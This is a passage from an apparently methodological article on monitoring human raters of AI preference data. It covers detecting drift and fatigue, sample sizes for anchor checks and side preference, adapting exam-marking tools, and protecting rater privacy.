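Choosing anchors because raters once all agreed on them can create false drift, a problem Donoghue and Sgammato found in rescored examination scripts. The simplest way to avoid this is to choose the anchors first and then collect fresh judgements as the baseline.

Planned breaks can expose fatigue if the developer varies them at random. Suppose half the raters take a break after one hour and half after two, and everyone gets comparable pairs in the second hour. If the rested group is more accurate, fatigue is the likely cause. An improvement after the break also suggests fatigue, since the effects of learning or a new standard should persist through a break. A four-hour limit for everyone may protect raters, but the developer can't use it to measure fatigue because there is no comparison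 group. Raters shouldn't choose their own breaks in such a test, because those who feel most tired would stop first.

### How many judgements the checks need

Suppose agreement with the anchors' expected answers falls from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, a developer needs this many judgements in each period:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

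For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 1,090. In the Bradley–Terry model, this fall means consistency has dropped by about a fifth. The table uses the same standard for other changes and assumes all judgements are independent.

| Change to detect | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with anchors falls from 80% to 75% | 1,090 in each period |
| Agreement with anchors falls from 80% to 60% | 80 in each period |
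| A rater or pool chooses one side 55% of the time | 780 |
| A rater or pool chooses one side 70% of the time | 47 |
| Preference for a warm reply rises from 50% to 53% | 4,350 in each period |

A large pool of raters makes most of these checks practical. If 100 raters each judge 100 short pairs a day and 5% of the pairs are anchors, the developer collects 1,090 anchor judgements in just over two days. One rater working at that pace would need 218 working days for each period, and might change more than once in that time. Checks on individuals are therefore mostly limited to gross problems, such as a rater who nearly always clicks left.

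Checking one person for a side preference is easier because it needs no extra labels. In *The urban right to AI*, participants reportedly compared about 750 pairs in each two-week batch, close to the 780 needed to detect someone choosing one side 55% of the time. The project's total of 42,235 comparisons implies an average nearer 470, and at that rate each person would need just over three weeks to reach 780.

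Anchors take a lot of rater time when answers are long. In the research-report project, 16 raters working at the daily limit would judge only 24 test pairs a day in total, so the 1,090 pairs for one period would take about 45 days. At the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, that would be 180 to 270 hours of rating.

The choice of anchors affects these numbers. Pairs that are very close or very easy reveal little about consistency, because even a good rater is nearly guessing on the close ones and even a tired rater gets the easy ones right. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best anchors for detecting changes in consistency are pairs about 2.4 logits apart, which a typical rater gets right 92% of the time. With these, a developer could detect the same one-fifth drop in consistency with about 680 judgements per period instead of 1,090.

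Pairs of answers that are close in quality are better for measuring a side preference. A side preference of 0.2 logits gives one side 55% of the choices when the answers are equally good. When one answer is better by 1 logit, that share falls to 53.9%, and the developer needs about 1,270 judgements instead of 780 to measure the preference.

Clustering raises all these figures. If each rater contributes 20 judgements and the correlation between two judgements by the same rater is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 1,090 anchor judgements then become about 2,130, and the 780 for a side preference become about 1,520. Having the same raters judge the same anchors in both periods can reduce the number needed. If 10% of their verdicts change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 470 matched judgements are enough. However, verdicts can also look this stable because raters remember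 their earlier answers, so part of the reduction may not be real.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A developer who tests for drift at the 5% significance level every week for 20 weeks should expect about one false alarm, even if nothing changes. A result just past the threshold is a reason to collect more anchor judgements before retraining any raters.

### Which examination tools carry over

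| Examination tool | Use for preference labels | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed scripts with agreed marks | Carries over for checkable answers | Questions of taste need a baseline instead of a correct answer. |
| Limits on scoring shifts | Carries over | Varying the limits at random also shows whether they help. |
| Shared scripts that link markers | Needs change | Links between answers and between periods are necessary too. |
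| Rescoring last year's scripts | Needs change | Raters repeat choices, and the analyst compares pairs that had the same original verdict. |
| Fit statistics for each marker | Needs change | An unusual taste can look like carelessness, so someone should read the choices before removing a rater. |
| Separate severity estimates for each day | Needs change | Consistency, side preference and taste replace severity. |
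| Correction of marks for severity | Does not fit forced choices | Severity cancels there, but the correction still suits scores and "both are bad" votes. |
| Training markers to one standard | Does not fit questions of taste | It remains useful for factual errors and clear rules. |

Examination boards rely on having several raters judge the same items, but most preference data has little of this overlap. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reused a dataset in which most comparisons had a single label, and so kept only the small part with at least two. Adding a second rater to every pair would double the cost. Sending 5% of pairs to everyone, or to overlapping groups, would allow raters to be compared with one another for much less.

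Raters may also leave before anyone can measure a change in them. PRISM's 1,500 participants had 8,011 conversations, just over five each. In a project like that, the developer can give every new rater a few anchors at the start and compare people who joined in different months. This comparison detects a change in the pool, which matters more for the training data than one person's drift, but the developer can't tell from it whether individuals changed or different people arrived.

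Testing raters against an agreed answer is risky when the answer is a matter of opinion. The research-report project's stated aim was to align raters' understanding of the criteria without enforcing a single taste. But a rater who agreed with the researchers on 75% of such pairs would fail the 20-pair entry test about 59% of the time. If those disagreements reflect reasonable priorities, the test narrows the range of opinions while making agreement look better. Developers can avoid this by applying pass marks only to factual errors and clear breaches of the instructions.

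Privacy limits what a developer should publish. A permanent identifier with exact times can reveal when someone works, sleeps or takes a holiday, and information about stress is even more sensitive. Drift analysis needs the order of judgements and the time between them, but not the real dates. A developer could replace each identifier with a random code that stays the same throughout the dataset, and move all timestamps and the dates of any rule changes by the same secret amount. Moving each rater's timestamps by a different amount would protect privacy better, but it would hide changes that affected everyone in the same week.

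Routine controls are a modest burden for a large project. If anchors and repeats take up 10% of a fixed budget, the developer gets 10% fewer new labels, and the standard errors of ordinary estimates rise by about 5%. Random sides, separate random orders and the six fields in each record require almost nothing beyond the programming.
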